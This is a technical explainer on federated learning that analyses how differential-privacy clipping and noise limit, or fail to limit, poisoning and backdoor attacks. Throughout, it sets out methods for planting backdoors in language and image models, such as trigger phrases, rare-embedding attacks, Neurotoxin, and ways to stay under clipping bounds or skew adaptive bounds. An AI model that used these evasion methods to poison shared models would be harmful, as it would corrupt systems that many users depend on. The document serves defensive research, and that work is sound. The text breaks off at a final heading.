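# How differential privacy's clipping and noise affect poisoning defenses in federated learning

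## Federated learning, poisoning, and where privacy noise is added

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays where it was collected, such as on people's phones or in separate hospitals' archives. Each participant, or client, trains the current model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the model, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into a new model and sends it out for the next round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the words they type are good training data, much of it private.

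In federated learning, an update can leak information about the data behind it, and a client can deliberately send a bad update. Differential privacy is the usual remedy for the leak. It scales down any update that exceeds a fixed maximum size and adds random noise. Both operations also change what a malicious client can do, sometimes in that client's favour.

### A round of federated averaging

The server begins a round by picking $m$ of the $N$ clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends the chosen clients the current model, which is a list of $d$ numbers (the parameters); $d$ runs to millions even for a small keyboard model. Each client then runs gradient descent on its own data, which means that it repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the model's errors on a small batch of examples. In federated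 averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, a client can make several passes over its data before it reports back, because computation on a phone is cheap and communication is slow. Its update $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the model it ends up with and the model it received. The server adds a weighted average of the updates to the old model:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,\Delta_i$$

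Here $n_i$ is the number of training examples on client $i$, and $n$ is the total over the clients in the round.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives orders of magnitude for training on phones: a million to ten billion devices in total, 50 to 5,000 of them in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds before the model converges. When the clients are companies or hospitals, there are typically between two and a hundred, and most take part in every round. An attacker who controls one phone may therefore get one chance to poison the model, or none, while an attacker inside one of ten hospitals can interfere in all $T$ rounds.

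### Poisoning

Suppose the users of a photo app jointly train a model to label pictures, and an attacker who controls a handful of the phones wants the model to label green cars as birds (the example comes from Avent and colleagues). In data poisoning, the attacker fills those phones with pictures of green cars labeled "bird" and lets the app train as usual, so the phones correctly compute their updates from false data. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the app and sends any list of $d$ numbers, for example the update from the false pictures multiplied by a hundred. A client that may send anything is called a Byzantine client, a term from the study of faults in distributed computing. Below, $a$ is the number of malicious clients in one round, and $k$ is the number of malicious clients in the whole population.

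The green-car attack is a backdoor, since the model gives the attacker's chosen answer on inputs with a certain feature and works normally otherwise. The feature can also be artificial, such as a small visual mark. If the attacker adds the mark to training pictures, the model may learn to label any picture with that mark as a bird. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of backdoor test inputs that receive the chosen answer. Other attackers try to make the model fail on all kinds of inputs, which shows up as a drop in accuracy. A backdoor may not show up this way, because a model can mislabel every green car and still score well on a test set that contains few of them. The server also can't check the clients' pictures, because it doesn't have them.

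Data poisoning always ends in an altered update, so a defense that withstands arbitrary updates also withstands false data. Avent and colleagues conjecture that a defense against false data may not withstand arbitrary updates, and that model poisoning is provably the stronger attack, but they knew of no formal statement of this. They also note that far more clients may be able to poison data than to poison updates. For example, a user can mislabel photographs without breaking into the app that trains on them.

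### What differential privacy guarantees

Raw data never leave the phone, but Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that an update can still reveal what a user typed. In common language models, each word in the vocabulary has at least one parameter that changes only if the word occurs in the client's text. Anyone who reads the update can therefore list the words a user recently typed from its nonzero entries. The finished model can also leak data, because models sometimes memorise rare strings from their training data.

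Differential privacy limits such leaks by making the output of a computation partly random. Call two datasets adjacent if they differ by one individual's contribution. A randomised procedure $M$ (here the training run, with data going in and a model coming out) is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

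Whatever an observer looks for in the trained model, one individual's presence in the data can multiply the probability of finding it by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a slack of $\delta$. The factor is about 1.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the value Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017) chose for their experiments in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, it is nearly 3,000, which is a weak guarantee if the worst case is taken literally. Geyer and colleagues ask for a $\delta$ far below $1/N$, because otherwise a procedure could protect most clients while exposing a few completely.

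How much noise this takes depends on sensitivity, the furthest that one individual can move the quantity to be released. For a function $f$ of the data it is

$$\max_{D,\,D'\ \text{adjacent}} \lVert f(D) - f(D') \rVert_2$$

where the double bars denote Euclidean length. The Gaussian mechanism releases $f(D)$ plus normally distributed noise whose standard deviation, in every coordinate, is a multiple $\sigma$ of the sensitivity. For a plain sum of updates this recipe breaks down, because nothing limits how long an update can be, and the sensitivity is then infinite.

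### The private update rule

Clipping supplies the missing limit. The clipping function leaves an update alone if its length is at most $S$, and otherwise scales it down to length $S$:

$$\mathrm{clip}(\Delta, S) = \Delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta \rVert_2}\right)$$

With $S = 5$, an update of length 20 shrinks to a quarter in every coordinate and keeps its direction. An update of length 3 passes through unchanged. Adding or removing one client now moves the sum of the updates by at most $S$, so noise of standard deviation $\sigma S$ per coordinate does the job. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, built this into federated averaging under the name DP-FedAvg, and Geyer and colleagues arrived at much the same procedure independently. In its simplest form, the one that Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling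 the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, use, the rule reads

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i} \mathrm{clip}(\Delta_i, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 S^2 I)\right)$$

The weights $n_i/n$ have gone, and every client counts the same. (DP-FedAvg can keep weights, but it caps them, since a client with an enormous dataset would otherwise push the sensitivity back up.)

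Let $S = 5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $m = 1{,}000$. The noise on the sum has standard deviation 5 per coordinate, which becomes 0.005 after division by $m$. With a million parameters, the full noise vector has a length of about $\sigma S \sqrt{d}/m = 5$, which is also the maximum length of the average of the clipped updates. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new random direction each round, while honest clients' updates keep pointing in roughly the same direction.

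A smaller clipping bound $S$ requires less noise but distorts the honest updates that exceed it. McMahan and colleagues tune $S$ by trial. Geyer and colleagues set it each round to the median length of the incoming updates, and they concede that publishing this median without noise is, strictly speaking, a small breach of privacy.

The two original versions differ in where they clip updates. In the pseudocode of DP-FedAvg, the client clips its update as the last step of its routine. In Geyer and colleagues' version, the server clips the updates after they arrive. The two are equivalent for privacy as long as every client runs the program it received, which a poisoner has no reason to do.

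### Many rounds, many clients, many examples

Noise in one round protects what that round reveals, but training takes thousands of rounds, and each uses the same data again. Differential privacy composes, so the guarantees for single rounds yield a weaker guarantee for the sequence. The simplest theorem adds them, so $T$ rounds at $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ give $(T\varepsilon, T\delta)$. McMahan and colleagues use the moments accountant, which gives a much tighter bound and also accounts for the server picking clients at random, which means any given client probably wasn't in a given round. For a million clients, about a thousand per round and $\sigma = 1$, they calculate an $\varepsilon$ of 1.17 after one round and only 1.28 after a thousand, where simple addition would give 1,170. With ten thousand clients per round and the same $\sigma$, $\varepsilon$ is 3.06 after a thousand rounds and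 187 after a million.

Random selection is hard to arrange in practice because phones are available only when they are charging. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore use another algorithm, DP-FTRL, to train more than twenty language models for Google's phone keyboard. The algorithm's privacy guarantee depends on how rarely each phone takes part and how many rounds pass between its turns. A timer on the phone enforces that gap.

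The definition speaks of one individual, but it extends to groups. If a procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private, then for datasets that differ by $k$ individuals the inequality still holds with $k\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$ and

$$\frac{1 - e^{k\varepsilon}}{1 - e^{\varepsilon}}\,\delta$$

in place of $\delta$. This is group privacy, and it decays fast. At $\varepsilon = 1$ a group of five can change a probability by a factor of 148, and $\delta$ grows 86-fold. An attacker's $k$ phones form exactly such a group, and that is the route by which a privacy guarantee can become a guarantee against poisoning.

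A federated system must also define what counts as an individual. Under user-level privacy, adjacent datasets differ by everything one client holds, and under sample-level privacy they differ by a single training example. McMahan and colleagues insist on user-level privacy for keyboards because one person contributes thousands of examples and may type the same secret several times. They say that using group privacy to extend a sample-level guarantee to all of those examples would be impractical. Sample-level privacy suits hospitals better, where each record belongs to a different patient and nobody needs to hide that the hospital took part. The choice also changes how many individuals a poisoning attack involves, since a phone with 600 mislabelled pictures counts as one individual at the user level and 600 at the sample level.

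### Who clips, who adds the noise, and what the server sees

In the setup described so far, the server adds the noise. This is called central differential privacy. It requires clients to trust the server, because in the basic version the server sees each client's update before noise is added, and only outsiders are limited to the noisy result.

Clients who do not trust the server can use local differential privacy, adding noise to their updates before sending them. This takes more noise in total because each update must be protected on its own. Two clipped updates can be as far as $2S$ apart, so each client needs at least as much noise as a central server would add to the entire sum. If each client adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma S$ per coordinate, the variances add, so the noise in the sum of $m$ updates has standard deviation $\sigma S \sqrt{m}$. For $m = 1{,}000$,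 that is about 32 times what a central server would add.

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates, so each client can add a small share of the noise, $\sigma S/\sqrt{m}$, and the total is still $\sigma S$. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum. Suppose three clients hold 7, 12 and 5 and calculate modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count. With suitable masks they might send 92, 33 and 99. Each number looks random by itself, but they add up to 224, and the last two digits are the true sum, 24. Phones drop out midway, which would leave some masks uncancelled, so clients first give one another encrypted fragments from which the remaining clients can rebuild what is missing. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned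 Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the devices and stays secure when an adversary controls up to a third, meaning that the adversary cannot unmask other people's updates. The protocol does not check what goes into the sum, which Avent and colleagues list among its limitations.

Distributed differential privacy combines secure aggregation with small shares of noise added by each client. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) presents a complete system of this kind. Its noise takes integer values because the masks used in secure aggregation work on integers.

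| Form of differential privacy | Who clips | Who adds the noise | What the server sees | Whom the client must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server, or each client | The server, once, on the sum | Every update without noise; only the sum if secure aggregation is in use | The server |
| Local | Each client | Each client, enough to protect it alone | Every update, already noisy | Nobody else |
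| Distributed | Each client | Each client, a small share | Only the noisy sum | The secure aggregation protocol, and the other clients to add their shares |

Real systems mix these arrangements. Xu and colleagues describe Google's keyboard, where the phone clips its own update and the server adds the noise. For two of the models, secure aggregation also hides the individual updates. Users still have to trust Google to add the noise. Xu and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from what it receives.

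### Robust aggregation and detectors

Researchers designed robust aggregation specifically to defend against poisoning. A single large enough update can move an average arbitrarily far, so robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that tolerates some bad updates. The server can take the median of each parameter across clients, or drop the highest and lowest values before averaging. Under another rule, Krum, the server adds up the squared Euclidean distances from each update to its $m - a - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $m$ is the number of updates and $a$ is the assumed number of malicious ones. It then uses the update with the smallest total as the round's result, on the assumption that honest updates lie close together.

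A detector checks each update and removes the suspicious ones, and the server combines the rest. FLAME, for example, computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates, which depends on the angle between them but not on their lengths. It then groups the updates into clusters and keeps the largest. The retention rate, the share of malicious or of benign updates that get through, measures how well a detector works.

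Both approaches can mistake an unusual honest client for an attacker, because people photograph different things and their updates differ even when nobody cheats. Both also compare individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. Avent and colleagues mention one way around this, which is to approximate the geometric median from a few secure sums, but they leave open which other robust rules could work without access to individual updates.

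The attacker with the green cars therefore faces a different defense in each row of the table. A central server can clip the attacker's updates and, if secure aggregation is off, inspect them first. With local privacy, the server relies on the attacker's own phones to clip their updates, and it has to pick those updates out from very noisy honest ones. With distributed privacy, the server cannot inspect individual updates. These differences affect whether clipping and noise limit the attack or help hide it.

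## How clipping limits a malicious client

Averaging the clients' updates gives each client little weight, but an attacker who controls one client can make up for that by sending a larger update. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) tested this against a server that didn't limit the size of updates. Their attacker multiplied its update by 100, which cancelled the dilution from averaging. Immediately after that one update, the shared model gave the attacker's answer on almost all backdoor inputs and was as accurate as before on everything else. A single client that trained on false data without scaling its update failed to plant the backdoor.

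A server can remove this option by clipping every update itself. It then doesn't need to identify malicious clients or rely on clients to clip their own updates.

### The most one client can do

After clipping, no update is longer than $S$, so no client adds more than $S/m$ to the average. Now let a malicious client take the place of an honest one and send $\Delta'$ where the honest client would have sent $\Delta$. The average changes by

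$$\frac{1}{m}\,\lVert \mathrm{clip}(\Delta', S) - \mathrm{clip}(\Delta, S) \rVert_2 \;\le\; \frac{2S}{m}$$

The worst case occurs when both updates have length $S$ after clipping and point in opposite directions. With $a$ malicious clients, the two limits become $aS/m$ and $2aS/m$.

With $m = 100$ clients per round and a clipping bound of $S = 1$, a boosted update of length 100 moves the model by 0.01, compared with 1 if the server does not clip. To move the model by 1 despite clipping, the attacker would need to control all 100 clients in one round, or one client in each of 100 rounds.

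This guarantee limits only how far the model moves. A model can behave quite differently after a short move in a well-chosen direction, so a limit of 0.01 on the move does not directly limit the attack success rate.

### Ten clients against ninety

Whether 0.01 is a lot depends on how far the honest clients move the model in the same round. If $m$ honest updates all have length $S$ and are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), their squared lengths add, and the average has length

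$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{m S^2} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{m}}$$

In the example this is 0.1, although each update has length 1, because the honest clients' updates mostly cancel out. If $a$ malicious clients all send the same update, their updates don't cancel, and together they move the average by $aS/m$. They match the honest clients when $a = \sqrt{m}$, which is 10 out of 100. In a round of 10,000 clients, 100 malicious clients, or 1%, would be enough.

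Bagdasaryan and colleagues did find that updates in their word-prediction task were almost orthogonal. They can't be exactly so, or the clients would have nothing in common for the model to learn. If the cosine between two honest updates averages $\rho$ (0 means orthogonal, 1 means the same direction), the honest average has length

$$S\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.01$ and 100 clients, the attacker needs 14 clients instead of 10. With 10,000 clients, the attacker needs about 1,000 instead of 100. Slight agreement among honest clients thus makes large rounds much safer than the $\sqrt{m}$ rule suggests. That agreement weakens late in training, because the model has already learned what the clients have in common and their updates mostly reflect the differences between them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that backdoors planted late in training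 lasted longer than those planted early.

An attacker may not need to match the honest clients, because honest updates do not specifically oppose the backdoor. In another test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, five colluding clients out of 100 split the attack so that each update had an ordinary length. The backdoor still worked on half of its test inputs.

### What clipping leaves alone

Clipping limits an update's length but not its direction, so an attacker can simply train a backdoor that fits under the bound.

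The limit also applies to each round separately, so one malicious client that takes part in $T$ rounds can push the model by up to $TS/m$ in total, unless honest training pulls the model back in the meantime or noise masks the push.

The server clips each update by its length over all $d$ parameters together, so an attacker can concentrate the full length $S$ on a few parameters, while honest clients' updates are spread over the many parameters that their data affect. In a language model, an easy target is a word's embedding, the parameters that belong to that word alone. If no honest client's text contains the word, a malicious push of 0.01 is the entire change to its embedding. Honest clients don't counteract the push in that round or undo it in the next. The $\sqrt{m}$ comparison does not apply here because the honest contribution to those parameters is close to zero.

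### Choosing the bound

Raising the clipping bound $S$ distorts honest updates less but requires more noise for the same privacy, and no single value suits every task. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) found that typical lengths of honest updates ranged from 0.22 to 135 across six benchmark tasks.

How well clipping limits a malicious client depends on how $S$ compares with the length of an honest update. If honest updates have length 0.2 and $S$ is 1, a malicious client can shift the average five times as far as an honest one. At $S = 0.2$, it can shift the average only as far as an honest client can. Lowering $S$ to 0.1 shortens everyone's update equally, and the server may then have to raise its learning rate, the factor by which it multiplies the average, to keep training at the same pace. That restores the attacker's influence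 along with everyone else's. Andrew and colleagues tried server learning rates up to ten times the unclipped setting for this reason.

The lengths of honest updates also change during training. *FLAME* (2021) reports that they shrink over the rounds on three datasets, so a bound that was tight at the start becomes loose. *SparseFed* (2021) attributes a similar gap to the clients' learning rate, which sets the size of their training steps. When that rate is small, as it often is while training warms up, honest updates can be shorter than a fixed $S$, while a malicious client can still send an update of length $S$. *SparseFed* therefore raises and lowers $S$ with the learning rate.

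A low bound also limits honest clients, some more than others. Suppose the bound is $S = 1$. A client whose messages resemble everyone else's sends an update of length 0.8, which the server leaves unchanged. Another client writes in a regional dialect that the model predicts badly, and its update has length 4, which the server cuts to 1. Clipping reduces the dialect writer's pull on the model from five times the first client's to 1.25 times.

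The accuracy lost to clipping varies between studies. *MPAF* (2022) tests an attack in which fake clients try to ruin a clothing-image classifier, with a server that clips updates and then takes a trimmed mean. Lower clipping bounds reduced the damage but also reduced accuracy when there was no attack, from 0.85 without clipping to far less at bounds below 100. Andrew and colleagues saw milder effects. Clipping without noise improved results on three of their six tasks and slightly worsened them on two. They retuned the server's learning rate after clipping, which may explain part of the difference. Both results are averages over a test set, so a loss confined to a few dialect writers would hardly show.

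### When clients help set the bound

Since a good $S$ depends on the honest updates, many systems derive it from the updates themselves. In Andrew and colleagues' method, each client sends one extra bit, which is 1 if its update was no longer than the current bound $S_t$ and 0 if it was longer. The server averages the bits, adds a little noise for privacy, and uses the result $\tilde b$ to adjust the bound:

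$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cdot e^{-0.2\,(\tilde b - 0.5)}$$

The bound shrinks if more than half of the updates fit within it and grows if fewer than half do, so it settles near the median update length. The initial value hardly matters as long as it is low, because a bound that is far too small grows tenfold in about 25 rounds. On five of the six tasks, the adaptive bound did as well as the best fixed bound Andrew and colleagues could pick with hindsight.

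They do not discuss clients that report a false bit, but the effect follows from the rule. Let a share $\alpha = a/m$ of the clients always report 0, and let $F(S)$ be the share of honest updates no longer than $S$. Ignoring the noise, the average bit is $(1-\alpha)F(S)$, and the bound stops moving when this equals 0.5, which means

$$F(S) = \frac{0.5}{1-\alpha}$$

With 10% malicious clients, the bound settles at the 56th percentile of honest lengths instead of the 50th, and with 30% it settles at the 71st. Above 50%, it keeps growing. Clients that always report 1 push the bound the other way, to the 44th percentile at 10% and the 29th at 30%. One false bit among 100 changes the bound by about 0.2% in a round. A malicious minority can shift the bound but not control it, and how much the shift matters depends on how widely honest lengths vary. A higher bound gives the attacker more influence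 and adds more noise, while a lower one does the most harm to clients like the dialect writer.

If the server measures the update lengths itself, clients can't report them falsely, but a malicious client can still exert influence by sending an overlong update, which counts as a 0. The client loses nothing by doing this, because the server would clip the update to $S$ anyway.

Much the same arithmetic applies when the server takes the median of the submitted lengths directly, as Geyer and colleagues did. *FLAME* correctly states that the median stays within the range of honest lengths as long as more than half of the clients are honest, but it can still move a long way inside that range. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), which sets the bound at the median of all past lengths, makes the stronger and inaccurate claim that a malicious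 minority cannot control a median. The median remains a common choice, and *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses it to set the bound for the next round.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) shortens any update longer than the median length to the shortest length submitted. Under that rule alone, one client that submits an update of near-zero length could shrink every update above the median to almost nothing, including the honest ones.

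Google's keyboard team used adaptive clipping mainly to estimate a suitable clipping bound. Xu and colleagues report that an adaptive run for German made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. For British English, they started from a small bound to avoid heavy early noise, let the estimate settle, and could then fix $S$ at 5. A fixed bound can't adjust as the lengths of honest updates change, but malicious clients can't influence it once training starts.

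### The first test with both clipping and noise

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested their attack against user-level differential privacy. They used a model with 10 million parameters that predicted the next word in Reddit posts. The attackers wanted it to predict a chosen word after a chosen phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Each round had 1,000 clients, to match McMahan and colleagues' private training. The server sends the clipping bound to every client, so the attackers knew it and kept their updates just within it.

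With 5% malicious clients, or 50 in the round, the backdoor still worked for some sentences. The rule of thumb for 1,000 clients gives $\sqrt{m} \approx 32$, so 50 coordinated clients could have a large influence. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues fixed the bound at 15 and varied the noise, they excluded five of their ten sentences because those backdoors needed updates longer than 15. For the others, the attack still reached 25% backdoor accuracy with noise of 0.1 added to the averaged update. If 0.1 is the standard deviation per parameter, the noise multiplier $\sigma$ was about 6.7. Lower bounds and heavier noise stopped the backdoor but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy at its ordinary task.

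Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that differential privacy helps only by making the model worse. Their results are slightly more favorable to clipping, since a bound of 15 ruled out half of the sentences. The attack would also be hard to mount. With clients drawn at random, an attacker would need to control about 5% of all clients, or more than 4,000 of the 83,293 Reddit users in the dataset, to expect 50 in a round. But the researchers measured the backdoor after a single round, so the attackers had no chance to build it up.

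Their measurements also show that a backdoor fits under a clipping bound more easily when the model has seen less text that contradicts it. The update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had length 53.3. Replacing "is" with the much rarer word "tastes" halved the length to 26.7.

### Attacks designed to fit under the bound

Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, designed a backdoor triggered by letter combinations that almost never occur in real text. The attack changes only the embeddings of those combinations. They tested it on a model that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. One of the 100 clients was malicious, and ten clients took part in each round, so the malicious client took part about five times in 50 rounds. Without clipping, the strongest version of the attack ended with a success rate of 98.4% on the most unevenly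 distributed data.

Yoo and Kwak then looked for a clipping bound that did not hurt normal accuracy and settled on 0.5. At that bound, the backdoor's strength fluctuated during training but ended almost as high as before. Tighter bounds weakened the backdoor but also hurt normal accuracy. The 0.5 bound did weaken ordinary data poisoning, which produces a large update because it changes parameters throughout the model. Taking the median of each parameter across clients worked much better against the rare-word attack. Nearly all honest clients leave the rare word's parameters unchanged, so the median change is zero even when one client alters them. However, using the median made training take four to five times as long.

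In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to any kind of parameter. Their attack avoids the parameters that honest clients change most, so that later honest training is less likely to erase the backdoor. They tested it on ten language and image tasks, always against a server that clipped at the lowest bound that left normal training intact. They found this bound by training without an attacker, and it was 1.0 for one set of photographs and 3.0 for film reviews. They compared attacks by counting the rounds after the attacker left until the backdoor's success rate fell below 50%.

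In a next-word prediction experiment with ten clients per round, one malicious client took part in 40 consecutive rounds. Afterwards, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and the Neurotoxin version lasted 67. With 100 clients per round and 150 malicious updates, they lasted 56 and 154 rounds, although only one in 2,000 updates was malicious. Normal accuracy barely changed. Even the ordinary backdoor reached full success after 40 clipped updates. With $m = 10$, those updates could together move the model by up to $4S$, so the client made up for being unable to scale up its updates by repeating them.

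However, the schedule favoured the attacker. If the server picks ten of the task's 8,000 clients at random each round, an attacker needs to control about 800 to expect one in every round. When the malicious client took part only every second round, one of the ordinary backdoors lasted 11 rounds instead of 17, and its Neurotoxin counterpart lasted 51 instead of 70. Zhang and colleagues also ran no comparison without clipping, so their results do not show how much clipping weakened the backdoors.

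Clipping does better against attacks that depend on scaling. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide a small visual mark into four pieces and give each of 14 malicious clients a different combination of pieces to train on. Each client sends one update, scaled up by a factor of 100. Without clipping, the full mark still triggered the backdoor 120 rounds later in 99.52% of tests on handwritten digits, 79.52% on photographs of objects and animals, and 57.78% on traffic signs. Lowering the clipping bound weakened the backdoor and hardly affected normal accuracy. Liu and colleagues still conclude that differential privacy is vulnerable to their attack, partly because it outlasted an older attack at every bound they tried. Their clipping results support a more favourable view of differential privacy, at least against attackers that get only one update each.

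*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports less encouraging results from testing clipping against an attacker that knows the bound and always sends updates of exactly that length. On a standard set of small photographs, one malicious client out of 20 could plant the backdoor at every bound that still let the model learn. That number of clients is closer to a group of hospitals than to a population of phones. With 20 clients, each client's share of the average is 5%, and clipping doesn't reduce that share.

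## What noise on the combined model does to a backdoor

Under central differential privacy, the server adds random noise to the sum of the clipped updates. Clipping limits each malicious client's contribution to the average to $S/m$ per round, but an attacker can push the model in the same direction every round. The noise points in a new direction each time, so much of it cancels over a long training run, while the attacker's changes add up. How well noise protects the model therefore depends on how long the attacker continues and whether honest clients undo the damage in the meantime.

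### A steady push against random noise

Suppose $a$ malicious clients take part in every round and always send an update of length $S$ in one fixed direction, the direction that plants the backdoor. Together they move the average by $aS/m$ per round. The noise on the average has standard deviation $\sigma S/m$ in every coordinate, and because it is spread evenly over all directions, it has the same standard deviation along the attacker's direction. After one round, the ratio of push to noise is

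$$\frac{aS/m}{\sigma S/m} = \frac{a}{\sigma}$$

A lower clipping bound $S$ or a larger round size $m$ weakens the attacker's push, but it shrinks the noise by the same factor, so the ratio of push to noise doesn't change.

Over $T$ rounds, the pushes add up to $aST/m$. The noise is independent from round to round, so its variances add and its total standard deviation is only $\sigma S\sqrt{T}/m$. The ratio becomes

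$$\frac{aST/m}{\sigma S\sqrt{T}/m} = \frac{a\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose $\sigma = 5$, $S = 1$ and $m = 100$, with $a = 1$ malicious client. In one round, the client pushes the model by 0.01 against noise of 0.05, a ratio of 0.2. After 2,000 rounds, it has pushed the model by 20 against accumulated noise of about 2.2, a ratio of about 8.9. The total push equals the accumulated noise after $(\sigma/a)^2 = 25$ rounds. Five malicious clients would match the noise in the first round.

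The calculation assumes that the attacker is present in every round, that the useful direction never changes and that honest clients do nothing to resist. It also assumes fresh noise in each round, which excludes DP-FTRL, the algorithm behind Google's keyboard models, because its noise is correlated across rounds. Finally, it assumes a constant step size. If the server instead multiplies the average in round $t$ by a factor $\eta_t$, the ratio is

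$$\frac{a \sum_t \eta_t}{\sigma \sqrt{\sum_t \eta_t^2}}$$

which is largest when all the factors are equal. Changing the step size during training can therefore only lower the ratio.

The backdoor can fail even when the ratio is high, because the model may have to move further than the attacker can push it. Since the attacker can wait, a low ratio early in training doesn't rule out a working backdoor later.

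The noise also has components in the other $d - 1$ directions. With a million parameters, the noise vector in the example has a length of about 50 in every round, compared with a push of 0.01. Noise in these other directions doesn't hide the push, but it disturbs everything the model has learned, including the backdoor. Noise can therefore defeat a backdoor either by hiding the push or by damaging the model.

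The formula fits the early test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, in which a backdoor survived heavy noise. With 50 malicious clients and a noise multiplier of about 6.7, the ratio was already 7.5 after a single round. The researchers judged their attack more sensitive to clipping than to noise.

### When honest clients push back

Honest clients' training often counteracts a backdoor. If the attacker wants the model to classify certain 7s as 1s and honest clients have similar 7s with correct labels, their training moves the model back toward classifying those images as 7s.

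A simple way to include this is to let honest training undo a fraction $r$ of the displacement along the attacker's direction in each round. It then undoes the same fraction of the accumulated noise. The push stops growing when each round's gain equals the loss, at $aS/(mr)$, and the noise levels off at roughly $\sigma S/(m\sqrt{2r})$ for small $r$. The ratio approaches

$$\frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{r}}$$

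With $\sigma = 5$ and one malicious client, the ratio of push to noise levels off at about 2.8 if resistance is 1% per round. At 10% it levels off at about 0.9, so the push stays smaller than the noise. With no resistance, the ratio keeps growing without limit as training continues. Whether a given amount of noise is enough can therefore depend on how strongly honest data contradict the backdoor.

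### The same ratio measures privacy

The quantity $a\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ also appears in the theory of privacy. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines privacy by how hard it is for an observer who sees the output of a computation to decide whether a particular person was in the data. The computation is $\mu$-Gaussian differentially private if this is at least as hard as deciding whether one random number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean $\mu$, both with standard deviation 1. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, the best guess is right 54% of the time at $\mu = 0.2$, 69% of the time at $\mu = 1$ and almost always at $\mu = 8.9$.

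Two rules, both set out in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), connect this to the attack. For a single noisy release, $\mu$ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For a sequence of releases, the squares add, so that $\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \dots + \mu_T^2}$. A group of $a$ clients can change the sum of clipped updates by at most $aS$, and the noise on the sum is $\sigma S$, which makes $\mu = a/\sigma$ in each round. If every client takes part in every round, the whole training run has

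$$\mu = \sqrt{T\left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^2} = \frac{a\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}$$

For $a = 1$, this is the ordinary privacy guarantee for one client. *A Theoretical Perspective on Differentially Private Federated Multi-task Learning* (2020) also derives $1/\sigma$ per round before accounting for random client selection.

The match is no coincidence. An observer wants to find out from the model whether a group of clients took part, and an attacker wants its clients' participation to change the model. Any outcome that the attacker makes much more likely would also help the observer guess. The privacy guarantee therefore limits every strategy that the malicious clients could follow, including ones that change direction from round to round. At $\mu = 0.2$, their participation can't change the probability of any outcome by more than 8 percentage points compared with their staying away. (Compared with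 honest updates in their place, the shift can be twice as large, because a clipped update can be reversed as well as removed.)

At $\mu = 8.9$ the limit is almost 100 percentage points, so the guarantee rules out nothing. In the older notation, this is an $\varepsilon$ of about 77 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Proofs of robustness against a bounded number of attackers need the ratio to stay low, but an attack can still fail when it is high, for example because honest clients' updates counteract it.

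Random selection lowers the ratio considerably. If the server picks each client with probability $q = m/N$, an attacker with $k$ clients in the whole population has an average of $kq$ of them in each round, and the ratio becomes roughly $kq\sqrt{T}/\sigma$. With $q = 1\%$ and the numbers above, one malicious client takes part about 20 times in 2,000 rounds and reaches a ratio of only 0.09. An attacker would need 100 clients to get back to 8.9. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) gives an approximation in which the privacy parameter also grows with $\sqrt{T}$ and, when $q$ is small, in proportion to $q$.

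An $\varepsilon$ that relies on random client selection applies to malicious clients only if they are also selected at random, but many experiments place an attacker in every round or at fixed intervals.

### Adding less noise than privacy needs

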